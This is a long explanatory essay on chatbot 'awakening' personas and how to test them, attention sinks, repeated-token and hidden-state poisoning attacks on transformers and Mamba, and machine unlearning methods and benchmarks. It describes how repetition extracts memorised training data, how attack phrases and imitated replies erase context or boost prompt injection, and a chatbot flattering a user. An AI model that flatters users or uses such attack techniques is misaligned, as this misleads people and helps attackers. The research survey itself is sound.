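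Some prompts do bring out characters other than the assistant, as believers in the popular account say. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant, the models became economists from São Paulo, software with invented names, or mystics, depending on the model and the strength of the steering. The popular account is wrong to treat one of these characters as the real model underneath, since nothing in those results shows that the mystic is more fundamental than the economist.

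Role-playing doesn't explain why the personas mention spirals so often, or why GPT-4o produced these personas so readily. In a later account, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), Lopez says she has found no plausible explanation for the spiral theme, and that GPT-4o would take it up with little encouragement and no seed prompt. She also points out that Anthropic had seen Claude Opus 4 drift into similar language when two copies talked to each other, with no human in the conversation to please. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, about half of the accounts she was following stopped posting this material, so something about that model probably mattered. ChatGPT's new ability to draw on past chats may have helped to keep personas going. Users credited it, but OpenAI released it on 10 April, after the surge had begun, and Lopez thinks an update on 27 March is a more likely cause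 of the surge.

Role-playing doesn't settle whether a language model has experiences, just as playing a man in pain doesn't settle whether an actor has a headache. In a reply to *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a researcher at AE Studio cited then-unpublished work in which suppressing deception-related features made models more likely to claim subjective experience. The essay's author answered that AI might be conscious for all anyone knows, but that a chatbot is probably no more conscious in an "awakening" conversation than when it helps with geometry homework.

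Lopez quotes a user who believed for six months that his ChatGPT persona might be conscious. After a newer Claude model challenged the persona's claims, the user asked ChatGPT whether any of it had been real, and it replied that it had been trying to please him. Lopez suspects that this answer was also meant to please him, and she is probably right. Since the same tendency can produce both the claim and the retraction, neither is strong evidence.

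### How to test an awakening prompt

A user can test such a prompt without access to a model's internals. The first step is to write down what the prompt should do in terms that somebody else could check, such as "it will give itself a name and say that it is conscious when asked who it is" or "it will answer these 20 factual questions better than before". A prediction like "it will feel more alive" is too vague to check.

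The tester then turns off saved memories, custom instructions and access to past chats, since each could bring back an old persona, and opens a new chat for every trial.

The control prompt is the most important part of the test. Lopez's success rate of about one half is hard to interpret without knowing how often an ordinary request would have worked. A good control matches the awakening prompt in length and tone but replaces its supposedly special words. A second control can ask the model to play an AI that has just woken up. After each prompt, the tester asks the same neutral questions, and someone who doesn't know which prompt was used judges the answers.

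A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single success is little evidence that a prompt works. If two prompts were tried 20 times each, 10 successes against 9 would not show that one works better. A result of 15 against 5 would be hard to explain by chance, because two equally effective prompts would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 such tests.

Finally, the tester repeats everything on models from several developers, then asks the neutral questions in new chats with no special prompt.

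| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The awakening prompt and the controls work about equally well | The model plays the character that the text suggests |
| The effect appears only with saved memory on | The product supplies notes from earlier chats |
| The awakening prompt clearly beats the controls, but on one model only | Something in that model's training responds to the wording, perhaps an accidental switch |
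| The awakening prompt clearly beats the controls on every model | The wording resembles text that all of them learned from, or it suggests the character better than the controls do |
| The change continues in new chats without the prompt and with memory off | A leftover setting, or an update by the provider during the test |

Evidence of hidden knowledge requires the model to give correct answers that it doesn't give after the control prompts. The questions need to have answers that the tester can look up and has not mentioned in the chat. A new persona, even a striking one, is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

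## Experiments with inputs that wipe a model's working state

After a prompt brings out a new persona, the model can still use the earlier conversation. Researchers have found other inputs that largely cut a model off from the text before them. These are the closest documented cases of a reset by input, but they clear only the working state of one session. These inputs work differently in transformers and in state space models, a newer kind of network.

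### Why transformers attend to the first token

In a transformer, each attention head's weights at each position must add up to one. When nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its attention still has to go somewhere, and much of it goes to the first token or the first few. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes this need to place surplus attention as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks.

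Models depend on their attention sinks. To save memory, software can discard the stored keys and values of the oldest tokens in a long text. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rises by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens are discarded, and keeping just four of them prevents this. The meaning of those tokens probably doesn't explain the effect, since few texts depend that heavily on their first four tokens. Some researchers think that heads use the sink as a null position when no token is relevant, and others think that the model stores information there for later use.

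A sink token also usually has a vector in which a few coordinates grow to thousands of times the size of the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that this growth happens abruptly within a single layer. Later attention layers rescale each vector before using it, and when a few coordinates are huge, this shrinks the others towards zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that the resulting vector is nearly the same whatever the token was, and that in some heads its key lies close to the queries of ordinary tokens, which therefore attend to it. Sinks may not depend on the huge coordinates, because *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) greatly reduced their size with a change to training and the sinks remained.

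### How repetition imitates the first token

A long run of one repeated token can make a transformer stop following its instructions and write something unrelated. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to the attention sink, mainly in Llama 2 7B.

They found that the model creates its attention sink in two steps. First, the heads in the first attention layer make each token attend to almost any token except itself. The opening token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and its output differs from that of every later token. Then one or two neurons in an early feed-forward network, depending on the model, respond to this difference by adding very large values to the opening token's vector.

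The first layer therefore identifies the first token by detecting that it stands alone, so a repeated token later in the prompt can trigger the same detection. Suppose a prompt contains an instruction followed by a thousand copies of one token. The last copy attends mostly to the other copies, which all have the same value vector in this layer. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, so the output is close to what the token would get if it were the whole input. The last copy then receives the opening token's mark, the neurons enlarge that mark, and later layers treat the copy as a sink.

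Yona and colleagues also prove a limit theorem. Take a fixed passage, add more and more copies of one token, and look at the model's final vector for the last copy. As the number of copies grows, this vector gets as close as one likes to the vector for the token on its own. In other words, the passage eventually stops having any effect at that position. The proof uses the fact that the attention share of any single token is at most $e^{\delta}/n$, where $n$ is the number of copies and $\delta$ depends on the weights. For a passage of $k$ tokens and a single layer, the two vectors differ after the attention step by at most

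$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector. The feed-forward network that follows can enlarge this difference only by up to a fixed factor, so the difference in the layer's output also shrinks towards zero. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 20-token instruction would get 20% of it after 80 copies and 1% after 1,980. In deeper layers the first few copies still carry traces of the instruction, but they too become a shrinking share of the total.

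Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, and a large $\delta$ could require more copies than any usable input can hold. The theorem would also hold for a network with random weights. The measurements are therefore more informative about actual models. In Llama 2, when a token was repeated up to 500 times after a short passage, the first attention layer's output for it approached the output for the token alone. Producing a sink took about 450 copies in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

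Yona and colleagues tested for cause with an ablation experiment, which switches off part of a network to see what changes. When they set the output of the suspected neurons to zero, the vectors of both the opening token and the repeated tokens lost much of their unusual size in all four models. The same few neurons in each model therefore seem to enlarge both.

Yona and colleagues also tested a correction. While the model reads a prompt, a patch records one neuron's value at the second token, where no sink normally forms, and copies it to every later position, so that only the opening token can become a sink. Across five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning on three models, scores changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. They call these changes negligible, though Mistral got slightly worse on all five tests. These tests measure the patch's side effects. To show its benefit,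 the paper gives two examples in which it kept Llama 1 from going astray, which is thin evidence that it works in general.

The explanation also has gaps. The details of the first attention layer were specific to Llama 2, and some words did not produce a sink in that model no matter how the researchers repeated them in their tests. The theorem covers every token, so either these words need more repetition or they don't become sinks even on their own.

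### Losing the context and returning to pretraining

These results show that enough repetition can make earlier text lose its influence on what a transformer writes next. They don't show whether the model then returns to the behaviour it had before post-training.

Nasr and colleagues extracted thousands of memorised passages from ChatGPT with a repetitive prompt, and speculated that the repetition may have worked by imitating a special token used in pretraining. Developers pack several documents into one pretraining sequence and separate them with this token, so a model learns to disregard everything before it. In Llama 1 7B, the last layer's attention queries at the repeated tokens quickly became similar to the query at the opening token, which did not happen with ordinary text. But this model did not output any training data when it stopped repeating.

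They also found that only single-token words made ChatGPT diverge. In gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the probability of one more repetition fell from 90% to below 0.1% soon after 250 copies of a single-token word, but stayed above 99% after thousands of copies of multi-token words. This fits the mechanism in Llama 2, because an average over two alternating tokens differs from either token alone.

Yona and colleagues give an example of possible leakage from Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. After a repetitive prompt, the model wrote a short explanation of 3D printing that resembled a web page in that data. The match was a paraphrase, which would not count in a standard extraction test. Pythia and Llama 1 are base models, so neither can show a return to behaviour from before post-training. The evidence for such a return comes from ChatGPT, whose internals outside researchers can't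 inspect. Yona and colleagues list the connection between attention sinks and leaked training text as unexplained.

Milder repetition had milder effects in the models that Wang tested in *When More Becomes Less* (2026). He repeated a noun up to 30 times, started a new sentence, and measured how likely the model was to use the noun there. In all 13 open models, the probability for a typical word first rose and then fell as he added copies. The average fall from the peak ranged from 14% to 73%. Three of the models still predicted the noun confidently when the word to be predicted came directly after the repetitions, so the models had not lost the noun. Wang does not claim that the mechanism is the same as in the attention-sink studies.

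Newer designs may also behave differently. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes gates that let an attention head output nothing, which removes the need for a sink. It also describes models that replace most of their attention layers with layers that have a fixed-size working state, which can lose information more directly.

### State space models

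A transformer stores a key and a value for every token, so its working state grows with the text. A state space model instead compresses everything it has read into a hidden state of fixed size, which makes long texts much cheaper to process. *Mamba* (2023) introduced the best-known design for language. At each token, a layer updates its hidden state $h$ according to

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

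Here $x_t$ represents the current token, $A_t$ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, and $B_t$ determines how much new information it writes. The layer cannot access earlier tokens, so whatever this update removes from $h$ is no longer available to it.

The current token determines how much of the old state survives. The layer computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from $x_t$ and sets $A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$, where $A$ is a negative number fixed by training (in practice there are many such numbers). If $A$ is −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state, while a step size of 1.2 keeps only 30%. Six tokens with a factor of 0.99 each leave about 94% of the state, while six with a factor of 0.3 leave about 0.07%.

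*Mamba* presents this as an advantage, because a model can reset its state to discard irrelevant history, for example at the boundary between two unrelated texts. But *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) points out that a layer computes these settings only from the current token's representation. The layer does not check whether its state holds something worth keeping, so text that merely looks like a boundary could erase something important.

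Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, studied whether somebody could cause such a loss on purpose with a short phrase. Suppose every token in the phrase multiplies the old state by at most $\rho$. After $L$ tokens, at most $\rho^L$ of it is left. The last token's own contribution, of size $m$, outweighs this remainder once

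$$L > \frac{\log(\lVert h \rVert / m)}{-\log \rho}$$

If the old state is 100 times as large as $m$ and $\rho$ is 0.3, the right-hand side is 3.8, so four tokens are enough.

A long enough stretch of ordinary text would also satisfy the inequality, because every token shrinks the old state at least slightly. Mamba forgets even without an attack. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reconstruct a text from Mamba's hidden state. For a model with 130 million parameters, the overlap with the original was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of four tokens, but 66.6 for texts of 256. Tokens near the beginning went missing up to six times as often as those near the end. Whether a short phrase can do much more damage than ordinary text depends on how small $\rho$ is for real tokens, which must be measured experimentally.

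Le Mercier and colleagues first searched for six tokens that, placed after a text, would leave the hidden state of Mamba's first layer nearly the same as if the model had read only those tokens. The best result had a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This doesn't prove that the text had gone from the state, because a large new contribution can mask an old one that is still there. Phrases from a stronger search with the same goal mostly did less damage to Mamba's answers than phrases in plain language, so nearly overwriting the first layer's state isn't enough to make the model forget.

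### What the models could still answer

Le Mercier and colleagues tested forgetting directly. They gave models the abstract of a recent research paper, then an attack phrase, then six other abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The papers were from late 2025, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. They graded the answers with a skill score, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The seven plain-language attack phrases included requests to forget and imitations of a model's own replies.

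| Model | Type | Score with no attack | Average over seven phrases | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | State space model | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, mostly Mamba layers | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

The phrases cut Mamba's score by more than 60%, but the score was already low. Mamba answered about 62% of the questions correctly without the phrases (a score of 0.242) and about 55% with them, while guessing would give 50%. The drop is probably not noise, since five of the seven phrases had statistically significant effects. Ending the prompt with a reminder of the target abstract's title helped a little. It raised the average score under attack to 0.165, still well below the 0.275 that Mamba scored with the reminder and no attack.

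The comparison with transformers is harder to interpret. Pythia is the closest match, with the same size and training data as Mamba, but it performed close to chance from the start. SmolLM3 performed excellently throughout, but unlike Mamba, it had been trained to follow instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues say they know of no open Mamba model of that size with instruction training, so nobody has yet made the fairest comparison.

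Mamba does not seem to have been responding to the phrases as instructions. In a separate search, a fake reply saying that the earlier content had been deleted lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, while an almost identical reply saying that the content had been kept lowered it by 5.4 points. So the form of the text mattered more than its meaning, perhaps because an answer normally marks the end of an exchange.

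The paper's account of where in the network the failure happens is weaker. It reports a correlation of −0.97 between the benchmark scores and the size of one middle layer's output. But it also describes a decoding error that can cut the first letter off every answer given after one of the phrases, which makes the accuracy look like zero. A model that had forgotten everything would still be right about half the time. With the paper's corrected scores for prompts that end in a reminder, the correlation is only about −0.1, and it returns to −0.97 if that one phrase's score is set back to zero. The layer may still play some part, because a search for phrases that enlarge its output did find an effective one.

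Jamba resisted all the plain-language phrases, probably because its attention layers can still retrieve text that its Mamba layers have lost. An optimised phrase reduced its score to zero, but it contained the special end-of-document token. The same phrase also reduced the score of Pythia, a transformer with no hidden state of this kind to overwrite, to zero. Le Mercier and colleagues treat this as a mixed failure that isn't specific to state space models. Many models learn in pretraining that text before this token is irrelevant, which could explain much of the drop. Three instruction-tuned transformers resisted the phrase. Nasr and colleagues note that OpenAI prevents its customers from entering such a token.

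Le Mercier and colleagues regard a different test, which uses prompt injection, as cleaner evidence against Jamba. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model is processing for someone else. Putting a combination of attack phrases before the hidden instructions raised the attack's success score from 0.49 to 0.74 for Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 for Llama 3.3 70B. However, an imitated reply on its own raised the score by about 46% for both Jamba and the 70B Llama, a pure transformer. The extra success against Jamba therefore need not come from an overwritten hidden state.

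Mamba-2, a later version of the design, started with a score of only 0.117, and the seven phrases sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. A targeted search found 37 phrases that reduced the score to zero, the strongest of which lowered the share of correct answers from about 56% to 46%. Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid with a larger proportion of attention layers than Jamba, mostly kept its score of around 0.9, though one phrase lowered it to 0.68.

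### Clearing the working state and asking a model to forget

Users sometimes try to reset a chatbot by telling it to ignore all previous instructions. In a transformer, this request adds tokens to the conversation and removes none. The keys and values of the earlier text remain, and later tokens can attend to them. The model may act as if it had forgotten the text, but it can still recall it when asked a suitable question. SmolLM3 answered practically every question about the abstract after such requests. Even in Mamba, the request alone had no statistically significant effect. Imitated replies did more harm, though they didn't necessarily ask the model to forget anything.

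A long run of repeated tokens dilutes the attention a transformer gives to earlier text but does not delete that text. Later tokens cannot alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so removing the repeated tokens from the conversation would make the earlier text as usable as before. A pure state space model keeps no separate record of earlier tokens, so once its hidden state has lost something, the software has to feed in the text again, which it can do if it has saved the conversation.

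None of these inputs changes the weights, and the model responds normally in a new session, where Mamba's hidden state starts again from zero. A model that loses the start of a conversation has less information about that conversation. It gains no new access to what it learned in training unless the loss of context happens to bring out memorised text, as in the ChatGPT case.

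## How machine unlearning methods change a trained model

A prompt cannot remove anything from a model's weights, but a developer who can edit the weights may be able to. Research on this, known as machine unlearning, began largely as a response to data-protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, a right often called the right to be forgotten. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, list similar rights under Californian and Canadian law. Deleting a record from a database is easy, but it does not change a model already trained on that record, and no single weight in the model holds the record.

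### The retraining standard

The ideal result is the model the company would have had if it had never used the data it wants to remove. That data is the forget set $F$, and the rest of the training data $D$ is the retain set, $D \setminus F$. The company could get this model by training again from scratch on the retain set, but for a large language model that usually costs far too much. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by modifying the existing model.

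Training involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the examples come in random order. Retraining twice therefore gives two slightly different models, and the standard has to compare probabilities. An unlearning method is exact if it produces every possible set of weights with the same probability as retraining would. It is approximate if the probabilities are close. One common definition of "close" requires, for every set $S$ of possible models,

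$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. The numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set the tolerance. Suppose that 20% of retrained models would guess a certain person's home town correctly. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the share among unlearned models has to lie between about 18.1% and 22.1%. A method that brought it down to zero would fail.

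A model that meets the standard may still answer questions about the deleted data. Deleting one page that names the capital of France won't change the model's answer if a thousand other pages name it too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an example right when the example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. The score is near zero for a fact that appears in many places, so the correct way to remove one copy is to leave the model unchanged. For a phone number that appears once, the score may be close to one.

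The standard can also require that a model lose abilities it gained from the data, as well as stop revealing the data itself. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission. If those solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, proper unlearning has to remove that improvement, even on problems that were not in the data. Similarly, removing the influence of poisoned documents should also remove the trigger they introduced, but Yoon and colleagues cite a study in which existing methods often failed to do this.

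Restoring a checkpoint from before the model saw the data would remove the data's influence, but also everything else the model had learned since. Some older unlearning methods provably meet the approximate standard, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, point out that these need the table of second derivatives of the loss. For a model with seven billion weights, that table has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The methods people use on language models have no such guarantee, so all the evidence for them comes from tests.

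### The dispute over the word

Many papers use "unlearning" for other goals, such as making a model refuse certain requests or perform badly on questions about weapons. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for deleting a precisely specified set of training data, with a retrained model as the reference. They would call the rest suppression, obfuscation, editing or alignment, depending on the method.

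Their main complaint is that a paper may promise deletion but offer as evidence only that the model no longer gives the expected answers. A model that refuses every question would pass this test perfectly, whereas a retrained model would make reasonable guesses and get some of them partly right. They also object that many requests to forget have no clear boundary. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels, or other people's discussions of the films, and someone has to choose because the training data doesn't determine which.

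Triantafillou and colleagues also think the word covers too much, but they divide it differently. They call the removal of specific examples "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for the removal of everything that the examples represent. Given 50 toxic comments, untraining should leave the model as if it had never been trained on those 50, while unlearning should leave it as if it had never been trained on any toxic comments. Yoon and colleagues want to use "unlearning" for what is here called untraining. The distinction matters in practice, and Triantafillou and colleagues cite work on corrupted training data in which methods that did well when given all the bad examples failed badly when given only some of them.

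There is a reasonable case for the broader use of "unlearning". People who ask for removal often care mainly about what the model will tell others, and a retrained model might meet the standard yet still give out somebody's address because it appears on another website. Retraining the largest models is also impractical, and their developers may not know what a model learned from which documents. The word is already in wide use, and a qualifier could prevent most misunderstandings. Yoon and colleagues would accept qualifiers if each came with a stated guarantee and a matching test. Triantafillou and colleagues are less keen, because a phrase like "data unlearning" could describe either the method's input or its output.

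The narrow standard seems right when someone has a legal claim to have particular records deleted, but it fits dangerous knowledge less well. Nobody can list all the documents that contribute to knowledge about weapons, and a model retrained without the obvious ones might work out the rest from ordinary chemistry. Triantafillou and colleagues' wider definition has a similar limit because it requires an identifiable set of training examples behind whatever the model should lose, so they exclude very general abilities from its scope.

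### What the common benchmarks measure

The dispute matters for reading results, because the three best-known benchmarks test different things.

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a language model to invent 200 writers and produce 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the writers. Because the writers are fictional, the model's pretraining data can't have included them. Making the reference model, which is trained without the forgotten writers, takes little compute because it only requires another round of fine-tuning.

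TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question, researchers compute a ratio between the probabilities that a model gives to correct and incorrect answers. They then compare the two models' ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of this test. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A second score, model utility, measures performance on questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

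Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially in a small sample. Forgetting 1% of the authors leaves only 40 questions to compare. By the usual formula for this test, a gap of up to about 0.30 between the distributions would pass with 40 questions, compared with about 0.11 with 300. This easier test may be part of why methods look better on the 1% task.

*MUSE* (2024) tests whether a model has forgotten specific texts, such as news articles. Three of its six criteria are that the model no longer reproduces the text word for word, can no longer answer questions about its content, and doesn't reveal that it was in the training data. GPT-4 writes the questions so that only someone who has read the passage could answer them. For the privacy criterion, an attacker tries to tell from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a text. An unlearning method could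 also reveal that a text was in the training data by making the model much less likely to produce it than a model that had never seen it.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions that test for dangerous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cost over $200,000 to write. They test knowledge close to what an attacker would need, so that the benchmark doesn't give away anything too dangerous. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. Both before and after unlearning, models scored about the same on the public questions as on 122 more sensitive biosecurity questions that Li and colleagues kept private, which suggests that the public ones are a fair substitute.

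| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Test of forgetting | Is a retrained model the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Similar probabilities for right and wrong answers | Yes, but some later studies leave it out |
| MUSE | Particular texts | Little overlap with the original wording and answers; no sign that the text was in the training data | For the privacy test only |
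| WMDP | Knowledge useful for attacks | Multiple-choice accuracy near 25% | No |

The last column follows Yoon and colleagues, who conclude that WMDP measures suppression of a capability, not its deletion. A score near 25% also doesn't show why the model fails, because a model that had never learned the subject would score about the same as one that produces nonsense whenever the subject comes up.

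### Gradient ascent and the retain set

The simplest method runs training backwards. Ordinary training changes the weights step by step to make each training text more probable. Gradient ascent takes the texts in the forget set and makes them less probable. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, the method minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

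where $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set. The hope is that this undoes what training on $F$ did. But it doesn't retrace the original steps, since the model made those steps with different weights and went on learning from other texts afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent quickly drives a model's performance on other tasks to zero and turns its answers into gibberish. When they used it to make a model forget 1% of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell drastically. Stopping at the right step would help, but that step varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

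The formula explains the collapse. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss never reaches a minimum. Reducing an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand improves the loss as much as reducing it from one in ten to one in a hundred, although the model had already stopped giving the answer. The steps don't get smaller either. In ordinary training, the gradient for an example fades as the model learns it. In gradient ascent on a simple classifier, the gradient for an example with input $x$ and correct label $l$ is

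$$(1 - p_l)\,x$$

with respect to the weights for that label. Once $p_l$ is close to zero, this stays at about $x$, so every further step pushes with full force against something the model has already forgotten. The same weights serve everything else the model does.

An obvious remedy is to keep training on the retain set at the same time. The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{GA}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

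where $R$ is the retain set, or a sample of it, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Other versions penalise the model for moving away from its original predictions on $R$. This usually helps but doesn't solve the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent with a retain term still collapsed. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also found a large loss of utility with this combination, and traced it to the gradient-ascent term, because replacing that term largely prevented the loss.

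Another option is to train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Zhang and colleagues found that such models also tended to give that answer to common-sense questions.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' own method keeps the direction of gradient ascent but weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. It comes from direct preference optimisation, a post-training method in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only the worse answer, which here is the text to forget. If $p$ is the current probability of that text, $q$ its probability under the original model and $b$ a positive constant, the loss is

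$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\, \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{b}\right)\right]$$

Unlike the loss for gradient ascent, this cannot fall below zero. Its gradient for each text is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by the weight

$$\frac{2p^{b}}{p^{b} + q^{b}}$$

At the start $p = q$, so the weight is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. When $p$ has fallen to a tenth of $q$ and $b = 1$, the weight is $0.2/1.1$, or about 0.18. With $b = 0.1$, the weight is still about 0.89, because $0.1^{0.1}$ is about 0.79.

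| Probability of the text compared with the original | Gradient ascent | NPO, $b = 1$ | NPO, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| One millionth | 1 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

A small $b$ has more effect than the table suggests because $p$ is the probability of the whole answer. A 20-token answer becomes ten times less likely if each token loses only about 11% of its probability, and a million times less likely if each token loses half. With $b = 1$, the push would fade before the model had forgotten much. As $b$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

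Zhang and colleagues analyze a simple case, logistic regression on a few examples that hardly overlap. They prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a steady rate, while under negative preference optimization (NPO) the distance grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore doubles the distance under gradient ascent but adds a roughly fixed amount under NPO. Because the weights still drift, NPO delays the collapse but does not strictly rule it out.

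On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, NPO with a retain term was the only method that reached a forget quality above 0.05 on the 10% task while largely preserving utility. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted the strength of the retain term, it also passed that threshold when 50% and 90% of the authors had to be forgotten. The retain term improved forget quality as well as utility, up to a point. This makes sense under the retraining standard, because a model that had never read about an invented author would still answer fluently, with the wrong facts but in the usual format, which the retain set teaches.

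*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) concludes that NPO, the gentler method, removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent does. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a finding that affects both methods: lowering the probability of one sentence raises the probability of others, some of which may express the same fact in different words.

### Representation misdirection

Both gradient ascent and NPO work on the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations at a chosen layer. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) credits it to Li and colleagues. Before training starts, the researcher draws a random vector $u$ of length one and keeps it fixed. Training then minimises

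$$L = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation in the model under training and $h_{\text{orig}}(x)$ the activation in an untouched copy. The first term pushes activations for the forget set towards the target $c\,u$. The second keeps activations for the retain set where they were.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, so the target is $(6, 8)$. A sentence about growing a virus might start at $(2, -1)$ and one about stabilising a toxin at $(-1, 5)$. Training moves both towards $(6, 8)$. As they get closer, the later layers receive less information for distinguishing the two sentences or answering questions about either. A sentence about baking bread stays where it was. In effect, the trained weights apply a kind of activation steering when the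 text is about a dangerous topic.

The constant $c$ has to be large enough. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found that RMU can work well when $c$ is larger than the usual length of the forget set's activations. The paper's variant, Adaptive RMU, therefore sets $c$ for each example to a multiple of that example's activation length. Researchers also choose which layers to change. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, measures the loss at one layer and updates a selected group of layers.

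Li and colleagues report results for CUT, a close relative of RMU. CUT takes the activation for a prompt that calls the model a novice in some subject, subtracts the activation for one that calls it an expert, and shifts the forget-set activations along this difference instead of toward a random vector. On Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the WMDP biosecurity questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0% overall, but it fell sharply in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set.

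The random vector in RMU is also not essential. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced it with a direction associated with truthfulness, and the models still unlearned while becoming more truthful on a standard test. This side effect is useful, but it shows that a change meant for the forget set can affect unrelated behaviour.

Yoon and colleagues classify RMU as obfuscation because it puts the model into an artificial state that there is no reason to expect from retraining. A retrained model would treat a question about an unfamiliar virus like any other question it cannot answer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that RMU's changes are easy to reverse because they lie mostly along the directions in which activations vary most.

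### Edits at selected layers and weights

RMU uses the same layer for every example. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TULIP* that the right layer depends on the example. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all the authors in the TOFU dataset and another copy, the oracle, only on the authors to keep. The oracle correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about the other authors, presumably because many of those tokens are ordinary words. When they copied a single activation vector, the one at the last token, from the first model into the same layer of the oracle, the oracle predicted every token correctly.

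A perfect score is not very surprising, since a vector from the last layer more or less contains the prediction. The layer at which the transplant starts to work is more informative, and it varied widely from token to token. Kim and colleagues conclude that early layers compute the answer and later layers only turn it into output, with the boundary between them varying by token. They want unlearning to disrupt the first stage and leave the second intact, because even a model that never saw the data has the second.

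In practice no oracle is available, so their method, TULIP, estimates the boundary with a tool called the logit lens. This applies the model's final output matrix to the activations at an earlier layer, to see which token they would produce if the model stopped there. TULIP picks the earliest layer from which the answer's token stays in first place. At that layer, training minimises the squared cosine between the activation $h$ and the output vector $w$ of that token:

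$$\left(\frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert}\right)^{2}$$

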